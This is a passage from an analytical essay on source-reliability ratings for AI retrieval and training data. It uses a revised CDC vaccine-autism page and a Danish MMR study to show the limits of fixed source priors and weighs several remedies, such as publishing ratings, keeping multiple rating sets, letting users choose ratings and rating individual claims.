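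No new study had overturned the earlier research. The best-studied vaccine in this debate is the one against measles, mumps and rubella. A 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found that autism was 7% less common among those who had received it, with a confidence interval from 15% less common to 2% more common. This leaves little room for a harmful effect, but no study can rule out even the smallest increase. No vaccine could meet the revised page's standard of proof. That standard also implies that missing a tiny risk matters far more than frightening parents away from vaccines that prevent dangerous diseases.

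A fixed reliability prior would not have reflected the change. With Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's prior of 0.90 for government sources, a CDC page with a similarity of 0.80 to a parent's question would score 0.72 both before and after the revision. A journal article with a prior of 0.95 would need a similarity of at least 0.76 to outrank it. Training with web addresses as labels has the same weakness, because both versions of the page have the same address.

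Rating the CDC again would not help much if the new rating were an average over its whole website. Suppose the site had 10,000 accurate pages and 50 became misleading. Its reliability would fall from 100% to 99.5%, which would hardly affect its rank. Giving the whole agency a low rating would be worse, since most of its pages about subjects such as food poisoning would still be useful. A rating would have to apply to a particular subject and date, and someone would have to notice when it became outdated.

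### Possible remedies

Publishing the ratings and the reasons for them would let outsiders find mistakes and argue about thresholds. AI developers have been disclosing less, however. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that recent ones tended to describe their filters only in general terms. But publication also helps people who want to imitate a highly rated source, and NewsGuard's experience suggests that disclosing criteria will not end a political dispute.

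A developer could also keep several sets of ratings and run a search with each set separately. If the answer stays the same, the dispute over ratings does not matter for that question. If it changes, the system can show the user each answer and the sources behind it. This would be more informative than averaging the ratings, which can hide disagreement, since scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have the same average as three scores of 0.6. Running separate searches works only if the sets are independent and at least one of them is accurate.

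Letting users choose their ratings would suit the different risks they face. Someone deciding whether to take a drug could demand stronger evidence than someone writing a quiz. NewsGuard describes its ratings as information that lets people choose which websites to rely on, and the FTC's orders also allow an agency to exclude publishers when a client asks. But choice is practical only in retrieval, because everyone who uses a model shares its pretraining weights. Most people would probably keep the default settings, so the developer's values would still matter most. Others might choose ratings that favour what they already believe.

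Rating claims instead of sources would deal with the CDC's change more directly, because a system could accept the agency's advice on food poisoning and reject its new position on autism. NewsGuard already checks some individual false claims as well as rating publishers. This approach is difficult because there are so many claims, and many of them need experts to judge them.

Claim ratings need thresholds too. The sentence "studies have not ruled out every possible link between infant vaccines and autism" is literally true, so a checker who considered only its literal meaning would mark it as correct, but one who considered what parents would take from it would mark it as misleading. Following Jeffrey's proposal, a system could report how large an increase in risk the studies leave possible and let readers judge whether it matters. For the Danish study, the upper end of the interval is a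 2% increase, which is much more informative to a parent than "not ruled out".
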